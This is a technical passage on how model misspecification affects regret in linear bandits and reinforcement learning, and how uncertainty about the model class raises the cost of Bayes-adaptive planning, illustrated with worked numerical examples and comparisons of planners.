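The construction relies on the fact that at most $d$ directions in $d$ dimensions can be exactly perpendicular, but exponentially many can be nearly so. Lattimore and colleagues give each of $m$ arms a feature vector of length 1, chosen so that the inner product of any two lies between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$, with $\kappa=\sqrt{8\ln m/(d-1)}$. One arm, $a^*$, has reward $\varepsilon/\kappa$ and all the others have reward 0. The weights $\theta=(\varepsilon/\kappa)\,x_{a^*}$ predict the good arm's reward exactly and predict between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$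 for the rest. The linear model is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, whichever arm is the good one. Until the agent pulls that arm, it sees only zeros, which give it no information about the arms it hasn't tried.

With a million arms and 1,001 features, $\kappa$ is 0.33 and the good arm gives a reward of $3\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon=0.1$, that reward is 0.3, and the agent needs about half a million pulls on average to find the arm. The agent's regret over a million rounds is about 150,000, half of the reward it could have collected.

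This limit applies to every algorithm, including a Bayes-optimal agent with a perfect prior. Even if the agent knew that the true problem was one of these million and gave each the same probability, it would still have to try the arms one by one. Its hypothesis class contains the truth, but features with this much error carry too little information about which arm is good.

### The trade-off between accuracy and samples

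An agent that will accept a larger shortfall needs far fewer pulls. Suppose there is no noise and the agent only has to name an arm whose reward is within $\delta$ of the best. Lattimore and colleagues show that for some features, with enough arms, this takes at least

$$\frac12\exp\!\Big(\frac{d-1}{8}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\Big)$$

pulls on average. With 1,001 features, the minimum is about 19 trillion pulls for a shortfall of $2\varepsilon$, 540,000 for $3\varepsilon$ and 74 for $5\varepsilon$.

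They also prove that $4d\ln\ln d+16$ well-chosen pulls suffice for any shortfall above $2\varepsilon(1+\sqrt{2d})$, whatever the features and the number of arms. For 1,001 features, that means about 7,800 pulls and a shortfall of $92\varepsilon$. The lower bound does not rule out a shortfall as small as about $3.6\varepsilon$ with the same number of pulls. Both bounds grow like $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, apart from logarithms, but in this example they differ by a factor of about 25.

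The $\sqrt d$ comes from errors that add up when the agent extrapolates. Suppose there are $d = 100$ features, and the agent measures one arm for each feature, with that feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. It then predicts the reward of an arm whose features are all 0.1 by adding the 100 measurements and multiplying by 0.1. If each measurement is too high by $\varepsilon$, the prediction is too high by $10\varepsilon$, which is $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. A theorem that Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 guarantees that the agent can always choose which arms to measure so that the errors grow by no more than about this factor.

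A forecaster who doesn't choose the data avoids this growth. If the arms it predicts come from the same distribution as the arms it has measured, the average squared error after $n$ measurements is of order $d/n+\varepsilon^2$, with no factor of $d$ on the $\varepsilon^2$. Errors can still be large on a few unusual arms without much affecting the average, but an agent that looks for the highest predicted reward is likely to pick those arms.

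For regret, Lattimore and colleagues use an algorithm that works in phases. In each phase it measures a well-chosen set of arms, fits a linear model, discards the arms that look clearly worse than the best, and then doubles the number of measurements. Its regret is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{dT\ln(mT)}+\varepsilon\,T\sqrt d\,\ln T,$$

and it doesn't need to know $\varepsilon$. Ignoring logarithms, the second term overtakes the first after $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, or 10,000 rounds for $\varepsilon=0.01$. From then on, more data hardly improves the guarantee per round.

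In *Parallelizing Contextual Bandits*, Chan, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) find the same loss of about $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ per round for algorithms that choose the arm with the highest plausible reward. They suggest that richer features may be worthwhile at long horizons. By this formula, a feature set that halves the error reduces the long-run loss if it has fewer than four times as many features.

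### How a linear model can turn a small error into a large one

The phased algorithm needs a fixed set of arms. If the available arms change from round to round, an agent that relies on its linear model can lose far more than $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. Lattimore and colleagues give an example with two features and true weights of $(0.5,-0.5)$. For the first half of the horizon, the agent has only one arm per round, with features $(\varepsilon,0)$ and $(0,\varepsilon)$ in turn. With the true weights, the linear model predicts rewards of $\varepsilon/2$ and $-\varepsilon/2$. The actual rewards are $-\varepsilon/2$ and $\varepsilon/2$, each off by $\varepsilon$, so the agent estimates the weights as $(-0.5,0.5)$.

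In the second half, the agent chooses between an arm with features $(2,1)$, which gives a reward of 0.5, and an arm that gives 0. It estimates the first arm's reward as $-0.5$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a million rounds, LinUCB, a standard algorithm for linear bandits, usually adds only about 0.37 to this estimate to allow for uncertainty. The total is still below 0, so LinUCB never tries the arm and loses 0.5 in every remaining round. A smaller $\varepsilon$ doesn't reduce this loss, although the first half has to be longer for the agent to become confident enough to reject the arm.

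Linear Thompson sampling fails in the same way. With a standard normal prior on each weight and an assumed noise variance of 1, the posterior for the good arm's reward has a mean of $-0.5$ and a standard deviation of 0.045. The agent would try the arm only if it drew a value more than 11 standard deviations above the mean.

A Bayesian designer can repair this by including the modelling error in the hypothesis class. Suppose the agent assumes that each arm's mean reward is $x_a\cdot\theta$ plus a fixed deviation specific to that arm, and gives each deviation a normal prior with standard deviation 0.1. The agent can't separate the effect of the weight from the deviation of the arm with features $(0.1,0)$, however often it pulls that arm. Its posterior for the good arm's reward then has a mean of $-0.25$ and a standard deviation of 1.6. Under Thompson sampling, the agent tries the good arm with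 probability 0.44 in the next round and soon learns that its mean reward is 0.5. The repair removes the trap, which affects only agents that treat the linear model as exact, but not the loss from hidden arms.

Lattimore and colleagues also give a version of LinUCB that allows for the error, but it needs $\varepsilon$ as an input, so the designer has to know roughly how large the deviations are. When they wrote, no algorithm was known to achieve a similar bound without $\varepsilon$. According to *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023), Takemura and colleagues showed in 2021 that an existing algorithm, SupLinUCB, achieves such a bound without it.

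### One altered arm

A linear model may also be exactly right for every arm except one. Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, prove that any algorithm with the optimal regret of order $d\sqrt T$ on all linear problems must have regret proportional to $T$ on some problem of this kind.

The argument relies on counting. Suppose the best arm in a linear problem pays 0.5, 200,000 others pay 0, and an algorithm's regret over a million rounds is at most 10,000. The algorithm then pulls inferior arms at most 20,000 times on average, so it pulls some arm at most 0.1 times on average. If that arm instead pays 1, there is still a probability of at least 0.9 that the algorithm never pulls it. In that case, the algorithm behaves exactly as before and loses at least 0.5 per round, or 500,000 in total.

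The approximation error in this construction is large, and the arm that must be altered depends on the algorithm. The result is closely related to the trade-off between nested classes, because an agent can have very low regret on linear problems only if it neglects arms that the linear model rules out. An algorithm that ignores the features has regret of order $\sqrt{mT}$ with $m$ arms. The construction has $m$ proportional to $\sqrt T$, so this regret is of order $T^{3/4}$. That is worse than $d\sqrt T$ on the linear problem, but it still grows more slowly than $T$ on the altered problem.

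Ghosh and colleagues propose testing the linear model first:

1. Pull each of $d+1$ arms $k$ times.
2. Fit the linear model to the first $d$ arms and use it to predict the reward of the last one.
3. If the prediction agrees with the measured reward, apart from noise, use a linear bandit algorithm for the remaining rounds. Otherwise use UCB, an ordinary bandit algorithm that ignores the features.

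The test works if most sets of $d+1$ arms would reveal the departure from linearity. It will usually miss a single altered arm. With 1,000 arms and 20 features, the altered arm has only a 2 per cent chance of being among the 21 that the agent tests.

The choice of $k$ matters too. Ghosh and colleagues built a bandit with 500 arms and 50 features from Yahoo search-ranking data. The average reward was 1.13, and a linear model was off by 0.15 on average. With $k=70$, the agent detected the problem and switched to UCB, but the test took 3,570 rounds. With $k=10$, it missed the problem and incurred the high regret of the linear algorithm.

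### When the error does no harm

A linearity test can also reject a model that is good enough for choosing the best arm. That choice depends on the gap $\Delta$ between the best arm and the second best. If every prediction is within $\Delta/2$ of the truth, the arm with the highest prediction is the best one. Errors can grow by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, so an approximation error below about $\Delta/\sqrt d$ should be harmless.

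Zhang and colleagues prove this up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm, DS-OFUL, updates its linear model only after rounds in which the chosen arm's predicted reward was still quite uncertain. The number of such rounds is limited, so the modelling errors stop accumulating. In the other rounds, the prediction is accurate enough for the agent to pick the best arm. With high probability, total regret is of order $d^2/\Delta$, however long the horizon. DS-OFUL requires $\Delta$ as an input, but Zhang and colleagues show that SupLinUCB achieves the same order without it.

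They also prove a matching lower bound. If the error is larger than $3\Delta\sqrt{8\ln m/(d-1)}$, there is a set of problems on which every algorithm with sublinear regret loses about $\Delta$ per round until the number of rounds is comparable to the number of arms. Over longer horizons, such an algorithm can do no better than one that ignores the features, up to logarithmic factors.

In an experiment with 100 arms, 16 features and a gap of about 0.18, the error was 0.02, below the 0.045 given by the rule of thumb $\Delta/\sqrt d$, so it should be harmless. Over 10,000 rounds, DS-OFUL had an average regret of 236 with a well-chosen uncertainty threshold and 1,790 with one that was too high. OFUL, a linear algorithm that learns from every round, had a regret of 405, compared with 748 for SupLinUCB and 832 for the method with the linearity test. OFUL's regret grew by only about 5 in the last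 1,000 rounds, so the misspecification did it little harm.

The theorem doesn't cover this experiment, because with noise of standard deviation 1 its explicit condition requires an error below about 0.00007, roughly 300 times smaller than the experiment's. Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on telling photographs of cats from those of dogs, where $\Delta=1$. To keep the error at or below 0.01, they had to discard 85 per cent of the images. When they allowed errors up to 0.5, no threshold setting performed as well as it had with small errors.

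Sparsity is another condition that can help. Lattimore and colleagues were "only modestly optimistic" that it would. Dong and Yang (2023), in *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?*, assume that only $s$ of the $d$ features affect rewards. Their algorithm lists every possible set of $s$ features with a grid of possible weights for each. It looks for an arm on which two of these candidates clearly disagree, pulls that arm, and rules out a candidate that the result contradicts. It finds an arm within a constant multiple of $\varepsilon$ of the best, with a number of pulls of order

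$$\Big(\frac1\varepsilon\Big)^{s}\binom ds.$$

This removes the exponential dependence on $d$, but with $d=100$, $s=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the list still has 8.3 million candidates, and each pull may rule out only one. Unless there are more arms than that, the agent could do just as well by trying every arm. Dong and Yang also show that the number of pulls must grow exponentially in $s$ for the shortfall to grow more slowly than $s\varepsilon$.

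A bound on the model's error is especially important if the agent has to name the best arm with high confidence. Clémence Réda, Andrea Tirinzoni and Rémy Degenne showed in 2021 that the agent can exploit a nearly linear structure only if it knows how far the rewards may deviate from the linear model. Otherwise, an arm it has hardly tried could have any reward, whatever the model predicts. An agent that knows the bound can rule out arms whose predicted rewards are too low for the deviations to make up the difference.

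### Nearly smooth functions and nearly correct noise

The same analysis extends to Gaussian processes. In 2021 Ilija Bogunovic and Andreas Krause studied functions that differ by at most $\varepsilon$ from one that fits the agent's kernel. Their bounds add a loss of order $\varepsilon T\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ to the usual regret, where $\gamma_T$ is the most information that $T$ measurements can give about the function. For a linear kernel, $\gamma_T$ is about $d\ln T$, so the loss per round is again about $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. One of their algorithms requires $\varepsilon$ as an input, but another, which eliminates poor regions in phases, works without it.

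This framework covers a function with a sudden jump, but the guarantee is weak. If the jump has height 0.2, any continuous approximation has an error of at least 0.1 on one side of it, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.1 however well the kernel fits elsewhere.

A model can also give the right mean rewards but the wrong distribution around them. Lin Fan and Peter Glynn showed in 2024 that when an algorithm is tuned to achieve the lowest possible regret for an assumed reward distribution, and the real distribution is even slightly different, regret can grow like a power of $T$ instead of like $\ln T$. The most likely cause is that the best arm gives a few low rewards by chance at the start and the algorithm then neglects it.

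Suppose two arms have normal rewards and the better one pays 0.5 more on average. A tuned version of UCB assumes a variance of 1 and adds $\sqrt{2\ln t}$ to the estimated reward of an arm that it has pulled once by round $t$. If the better arm's first reward is more than $\sqrt{2\ln T}$ below the other arm's mean, the algorithm is likely never to pull the better arm again, which leads to a loss of $0.5\,T$ over $T$ rounds. The probability of such a low first reward falls roughly like $1/T$ if the true variance is 1, but only like $1/\sqrt T$ if it is 2. With a variance of 2, this event alone adds about 12 to the expected regret over a million rounds and about 230 over a billion. The standard theory for a variance of 1 gives a total regret of about 55 over a million rounds and 83 over a billion.

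Fan and Glynn show that more exploration makes UCB more robust. In this example, assuming a variance of 2 would prevent the problem and roughly double the logarithmic regret when the variance is really 1. For a Bayesian agent with normal rewards, assuming a variance of 2 is the same as tempering the likelihood with a power of 1/2. The fragility comes from tuning an algorithm to one assumed distribution, so it doesn't apply to all algorithms.

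### Longer sequences of decisions

Hidden arms arise in reinforcement learning because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of an episode. In *Is a good representation sufficient for sample-efficient reinforcement learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) consider episodes of $L$ steps in which linear functions of $d$ features approximate the transition probabilities and rewards. If the approximation error is of order $\sqrt{L/d}$ or larger, an agent may need exponentially many episodes to find a nearly optimal policy.

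The number $\sqrt{L/d}$ also follows from the bandit construction. With two actions per step, a 20-step episode can end in about a million ways, and each ending can serve as an arm. Hiding a reward of 1 at one of these endings requires a feature error $\kappa$ of 0.33 with 1,001 features and 0.11 with 10,001.

Smaller approximation errors can still lead to much larger losses. Lattimore and colleagues study an agent with a simulator that it can start from any state. If $d$ features approximate the value of every policy to within $\varepsilon$, the agent can find a policy whose shortfall from the optimum is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For $d=100$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this is $1{,}000\varepsilon$, ignoring constants. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can earn a discounted total of more than 10, so the guarantee is informative only when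 $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.01.

Without a simulator, the agent also has to reach the states it wants to learn about. For this setting, Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, use a different measure of error, which is how closely the features can represent the result of applying one step of the Bellman equation to any value function they can represent. If this error is at most $\mathcal I$, their algorithm loses about $\mathcal I\sqrt d$ per step in the long run, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors. With 100 features, 20 steps and $\mathcal I=0.001$, the loss is about 0.2 per episode. They left open whether an agent can run the algorithm efficiently.

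### Agnostic guarantees

All of these bounds assume that the model is close to the truth. An agnostic guarantee makes no such assumption. The designer chooses a class of policies, and the agent has to do nearly as well as the best of them, however badly any model fits. (Robust regret also drops the need for a complete model, but it requires a partial hypothesis to be true.)

Bayesian updating gives no agnostic guarantee, even in the simplest cases. The firm that alternates between two prices forever would earn more by always charging the lower one, which is optimal under one of its own models.

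In contextual bandits, agnostic learning takes a manageable number of rounds. If the agent picks one of $K$ actions at random, it has a $1/K$ chance of matching any given policy's choice, so each round provides evidence about many policies at once. The agent needs on the order of $K\ln N/\alpha^2$ rounds to find a policy within $\alpha$ of the best of $N$. With two actions, a million policies and $\alpha=0.1$, this is about 2,800 rounds, ignoring constants.

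In an episode of 20 steps with two possible actions at each step, random actions have about a one-in-a-million chance of matching a given policy throughout. The agent then needs about a million times as many episodes, unless it tests each policy separately, which also takes very many episodes. No method can avoid this in general. Suppose each policy is a fixed sequence of 20 button presses, and only one of the roughly one million possible sequences earns a reward. Each failed attempt rules out only one policy, so any algorithm needs about half a million episodes on average.

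Some policy classes are easier to learn. Zeyu Jia, Gene Li and colleagues showed in 2023 that the difficulty of learning a class with a simulator depends on how many state–action pairs its policies can reach at a given step, counted in the deterministic environment where that number is largest. If the number is small, an agent with a simulator can learn the class agnostically, without any assumption about the real environment. But they also found a policy class for which the number is small and an agent without a simulator still needs more than polynomially many episodes.

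## What uncertainty about the model class does to the cost of planning

The lower bounds on pulls and episodes apply even to an agent with unlimited computing power. A real agent has limited computing power, and a wider prior can make its next action much harder to compute. No program can compute AIXI's next action exactly, but in smaller problems one can count what the agent has to calculate.

### Counting beliefs

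For two independent Bernoulli arms with Beta priors, the success and failure counts of each arm determine the belief. These four counts add up to at most $T$, the total number of pulls, so there are $\binom{T+4}{4}$ possible count vectors, or 4,598,126 for $T = 100$. With $K$ arms there are $\binom{T+2K}{2K}$.

| Arms | 10 pulls | 100 pulls | 1,000 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,001 | 4.6 million | 42 billion |
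| 3 | 8,008 | 1.7 billion | $1.4\times10^{15}$ |
| 5 | 184,756 | 47 trillion | $2.9\times10^{23}$ |

The two-armed problem is easier to solve exactly than its reputation suggests. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, found that most published exact solutions stopped at around 100 pulls. His program solved problems of 1,000 pulls in minutes and 4,000 in days on an ordinary computer. With 32 GB of memory, the limit was about 4,440 pulls.

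Adding a class to the prior doesn't always add to the beliefs an agent has to plan over. If every class treats each arm as a coin with a fixed chance of success, the four counts of successes and failures on the two arms still determine the posterior, whatever prior each class puts on those chances. With ten such classes, an agent planning for 100 pulls still has 4.6 million possible count vectors, but it calculates ten marginal likelihoods for each vector.

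The number of beliefs that exact planning must consider grows when a new class makes more features of the history matter. If the designer adds a class in which an arm's chance of giving a reward may differ between odd and even rounds, the agent needs separate counts for the two kinds of round, and the number of count vectors for 100 pulls rises to 8.4 billion. If a class lets rewards depend on the exact order of earlier pulls and results, each of the $4^{100}$ (about $10^{60}$) histories may lead to a different belief. Exact planning must consider these beliefs even if the new class has only 1 per cent of the prior weight.

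### Why a shared class breaks the Gittins index

For independent arms and discounted reward, the Gittins index avoids the joint count because each arm's index depends only on that arm's own successes and failures. These have 5,151 possible combinations in 100 pulls, so five arms need at most 25,755 index values, compared with 47 trillion joint count vectors. The calculated values are still approximate, because programs have to cut off the infinite horizon. Jacko adds that for two arms and a fixed number of pulls, exact planning may be simpler.

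Uncertainty about a class that the arms share breaks the independence that the index requires. Suppose there are two classes, each with a single hypothesis, and a discount factor of 0.9:

| Class | Prior weight | Arm A always pays | Arm B always pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |

Arm B's index comes from pulling it once and continuing only if it gives a reward. Since the rewards after the first pull have a total weight of 9, the index is $(0.2+0.2\times9)/(1+0.2\times9)=0.714$. Arm A's reward never exceeds 0.7, so its index is lower, and the index rule pulls B first.

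But a pull of A also reveals the class. Starting with A is worth $0.68+9\times(0.2\times1+0.8\times0.7)=7.52$, while starting with B is worth $0.2+6.84=7.04$. The index rule starts with B and loses 0.48, because it gives up immediate reward to learn something that A would also have revealed. If the arms kept the same chances of each payment but were independent, B would be the better first pull by 0.01.

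The agent therefore has to plan over joint beliefs again. Adding a second model class to a bandit with many arms may not increase the number of count vectors, but the agent can no longer use the method that let it plan without enumerating them.

### How hard planning is in general

An agent that doesn't know which of several MDPs it faces is solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem in which part of the state is hidden, in this case the identity of the MDP. According to the general results summarised in *Bayes-CPACE* (2018), finding the best policy for a POMDP is PSPACE-complete with a finite horizon and undecidable with an infinite one. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and researchers expect them to take exponential time. No program can solve every case of an undecidable problem exactly, but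 an agent that discounts future rewards can still find a policy arbitrarily close to optimal by ignoring rewards far in the future.

These results don't settle the matter for Bayes-adaptive problems, since a special case can be easier than the general one. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) studies the relevant case. The agent has a complete description of $L$ MDPs with the same states, actions and rewards, and knows the probability of each. One is drawn at the start of each episode and stays fixed until the episode ends. The agent sees the state but not which MDP it is in. With $L=1$ this is ordinary planning, which takes polynomial time. The paper cites an earlier result that finding the optimal policy is PSPACE-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

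One might hope that planning becomes easy if the candidates are easy to tell apart. Chen and colleagues assume that, for every state and action, any two candidates' distributions over the next state differ by at least $\delta$ in total variation. Even then, approximating the optimal value to within $\varepsilon$ is NP-hard. They give an algorithm that plans over complete histories for the first $W$ steps, then picks the most likely MDP and follows its optimal policy. The probability of picking the wrong one is at most $Le^{-\delta^2(W-1)/2}$. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the running time is a polynomial multiplied by

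$$(SA)^{2\ln(L/\varepsilon)/\delta^2}.$$

For five states, two actions, ten candidates, $\delta=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this factor is about $10^{37}$. Doubling the number of candidates multiplies it by about 350,000.

A much better worst-case algorithm is unlikely. Chen and colleagues prove that the exponent must grow almost in proportion to $\ln(L/\varepsilon)/\delta^2$ if the exponential time hypothesis is true. This widely believed conjecture says that a standard logic problem with $n$ variables takes time exponential in $n$. A longer horizon helps an agent learn an unknown mixture of MDPs, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to plan with a known mixture.

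Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, obtain a similar running time for POMDPs where every observation gives some information about the hidden state. That condition fails when the hidden part is the choice of model, because the current state looks the same under every candidate model and only transitions help tell the models apart. Giving up the single prior doesn't remove the difficulty either, since small extensions of the linear robust bandit are NP-hard.

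### When learning ends early

Planning over beliefs is necessary only while the agent still has something to learn. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (Arumugam and Singh, 2022) uses this to measure how hard a problem is. It assumes a finite class of $M$ known MDPs that contains the true one and, for exact planning, a finite number $N$ of possible beliefs. The information horizon $I$ is the first step by which the agent is certain of the true MDP, whatever policy it followed and whatever happened.

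Ordinary backward planning takes time of order $MS^2A\cdot NT$. If $I$ is finite, the agent can solve the $M$ MDPs separately and plan over beliefs only for the first $I$ steps, which takes

$$MS^2A\,\big(NI+T-I\big).$$

With a million beliefs, a horizon of 1,000 and an information horizon of 10, this is about a hundred times less work.

But few exploration problems have a finite information horizon $I$. In a bandit with a safe arm, the agent could keep pulling the safe arm and never learn anything, so $I$ is infinite. $I$ is also infinite if the agent must tell a coin with chance 0.4 from one with chance 0.6, because no finite number of tosses makes the agent certain. Arumugam and Singh suggest considering a smaller set of policies when the definition is too strict, and acknowledge that a designer will seldom know $I$ in advance.

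Their second proposal merges similar beliefs. The planner chooses a finite set of representative beliefs, including certainty in each hypothesis, such that every belief is within total variation distance $r$ of a representative. It then plans as if the agent always held one of these. This can shorten the information horizon, since nearly certain beliefs become certain ones. With rewards between 0 and 1, the resulting policy loses at most

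$$4r(T-1)T^2$$

compared with the Bayes-optimal one. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 over ten steps, $r$ must be no more than 1/3,600. A comparison of volumes shows that the planner then needs at least 1,800 representative beliefs for two hypotheses, 2.2 million for three and 2.4 trillion for five. Two Bernoulli arms have only 1,001 count vectors in ten pulls, so exact planning would be far cheaper there. The bound covers the worst case and may be very loose, but Arumugam and Singh report no experiments that would show by how much.

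Coarser merging can remove the hypotheses that a designer added as a precaution. If $r=0.05$, the planner may merge a belief that gives a diffuse prior 1 per cent of the weight with certainty in the main class. The true posterior still contains the diffuse prior, but the plan then includes no exploration to test it, so its weight may never rise enough to affect the plan.

### Methods that assume the learning away

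Many reinforcement learning methods avoid planning over beliefs by learning action values directly from experience. They are called model-free because they don't model the transitions. *Bayesian Exploration Networks* divides the existing Bayesian versions into two groups. Methods in the first group hold the current belief fixed when they calculate future rewards. Those in the second calculate how much each action would be worth if the agent knew the true hypothesis, and average the results:

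$$Q(s,a)=\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,Q^*_\theta(s,a).$$

This amounts to assuming that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action.

The paper uses the tiger problem, in which an agent can listen before choosing between two doors, to show that averaging methods can fail to be Bayes-optimal. It calls their policies "arbitrarily" suboptimal, but its formal result is only that an averaging method and the Bayes-optimal calculation may have no optimal policy in common. A variant of the problem supports the stronger claim. Suppose there are 100 rounds and the same door is right in all of them. In each round, opening the right door gives a reward of 1, opening the wrong one gives −10, and waiting gives 0. Listening gives −0.1 and reveals which door is right.

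With $n$ rounds left, the averaging method assigns a value of $n-1$ to waiting, $n-1.1$ to listening and $n-5.5$ to opening a door. It waits in every round and earns nothing, because it always assumes the right door will be known by the next round. The Bayes-optimal agent listens once and earns 98.9. The difference grows without limit with the number of rounds. A planner that holds its belief fixed also waits forever, since it assigns no benefit to listening.

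The paper's alternative, the Bayesian exploration network, calculates values from the whole history, so they can include the later benefit of listening. It models uncertainty about a single number, the immediate reward plus the estimated value of what follows. Such a model is easier to fit than a distribution over many state variables. With one standard method, estimating a normal distribution takes 19 samples in two dimensions and 842,000 in ten for the same accuracy.

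In a search-and-rescue task on a 7-by-7 grid with eight hazards and four victims, the network learned to listen before acting, while a leading averaging method didn't. The network is Bayes-optimal only if its training runs to completion after every observation. In practice it takes only a few training steps each time. The paper gives experimental evidence that this is enough but doesn't bound the loss.

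### The same prior under different planners

A richer prior is useful only if the planner can act on it. The earlier problem has ten pulls, a safe arm that pays 0.5, and another arm with equal prior weight on two classes, the all-or-nothing machine and the coin with a known chance of 0.4. The exact planner expects a total of 5.77. A planner that holds its belief fixed uses only the forecast of 0.4, so it never tries the other arm and gets 5. An agent that considered only the coin would also get 5, so adding the all-or-nothing class doesn't help this planner. The averaging method also gets 5.

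Thompson sampling gets about 5.31, because it often tests the arm late and sometimes goes back to the safe arm after a success. With each added model class, the agent has one more posterior to update, but it still solves only one sampled model at a time. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) gives counterexamples to the common practice of pairing rich models with Thompson sampling and reports gains from fuller Bayesian planning.

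An agent can also plan with the average model, holding its belief fixed, and add a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose the bonus in the ten-pull problem is proportional to the standard deviation of the arm's chance of paying. If the multiplier is between about 0.29 and 1.5, the agent tries the arm, stays with it until the first failure and gets the full 5.77. With a smaller multiplier, it never tries the arm. With a larger one, it keeps pulling after a failure to find out whether the arm is a coin or a machine that never pays, although the safe arm is better in both cases. Adding model classes can create more of these distinctions that don't affect which arm is best.

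Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, replace the expected reward $\bar r$ with a blend,

$$(1-u)\,\bar r(s,a)+u\,e(s,a),$$

where $e$ measures how much the hypotheses disagree about the action's results and $u$ is $e$ divided by its largest possible value. An unreliable reward estimate therefore counts for little at first. For a set of priors that includes the usual Dirichlet prior on transitions, they prove that regret grows like $\sqrt{SAT}$ for a given discount factor. This matches the best possible rate at long horizons, apart from logarithms.

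On a standard five-state chain task, EUBRL earned 3,473 on average over 1,000 steps, compared with 3,158 for Thompson sampling and 3,078 for planning with the average model and no bonus. Two other bonus methods scored within 11 points of EUBRL, so this task gives little evidence that the blend in particular helps. BEETLE earned only 1,754. It tries to approximate the Bayes-optimal policy directly, which doesn't help if the approximation is poor.

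EUBRL's bonus also depends on the prior. Ma and Lee construct a two-armed bandit in which a confidently wrong prior makes the measured uncertainty small. With a scaling factor of 1 on the bonus, the agent is likely to choose the worse arm in an unlimited number of steps, falling short by a fixed amount each time. The Beta$(40,60)$ planner fails in the same way.

A tree search over beliefs follows possible actions and results forward from the current belief. In the ten-pull problem, a search that looks two pulls ahead gives a value of 0.98 to trying the other arm and 1 to staying with the safe arm, so the agent doesn't explore. With three pulls, the values are 1.57 and 1.5, so the agent explores. If the all-or-nothing class has only 9 per cent of the weight, the search must look all ten pulls ahead before exploring seems worthwhile, which means following 59,049 possible paths instead of 27.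 Each class usually gets less weight as the designer adds more classes, so the search may have to go deeper.

Practical methods sample paths instead of examining them all. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) uses a recent version for tasks such as reaching a goal while avoiding certain states. Each simulation follows a sampled model through the tree to a new belief, estimates the value from there and passes the result back up. In problems with discrete states, the estimate comes from following a policy the agent has learned from its real interactions. Arumugam and Singh observe that such methods often implicitly assume the agent's uncertainty ends very soon. Each simulation needs only one sampled model, however many classes there are, but a class with 1 per cent of the weight appears in only about one simulation in a hundred.

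With **meta-trained policies**, the designer does most of the computing in advance, by training a network with memory on many tasks drawn from the prior. The network learns to choose actions from the history, and with perfect training it would get 5.77 in the ten-pull problem. Adding a class hardly changes the work per decision, but the designer has to retrain the network on a wider range of tasks. A rare class contributes few training tasks, so the network may never learn to explore for it. Some methods also simplify the belief. According to *Bayesian Exploration Networks*, VariBAD keeps a posterior over only a small part of the model, so it loses Bayes-optimality.

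| Planner | What it leaves out | Expected total in the ten-pull problem | What an added class costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | nothing | 5.77 | sometimes only another likelihood, sometimes many more beliefs |
| Thompson sampling | the value of information | 5.31 | one more posterior to update |
| Average model | all future learning | 5.00 | one more posterior to update and average |
| Average model with bonus | future learning, with the bonus as a substitute | 5.77 if well tuned | the same, and possibly a new bonus size |
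| Tree search | paths that are too long or that it never samples | 5.00 at depth two, 5.77 from depth three | deeper search or more simulations |
| Meta-trained policy | whatever training failed to teach | 5.77 with perfect training | new training on more tasks |
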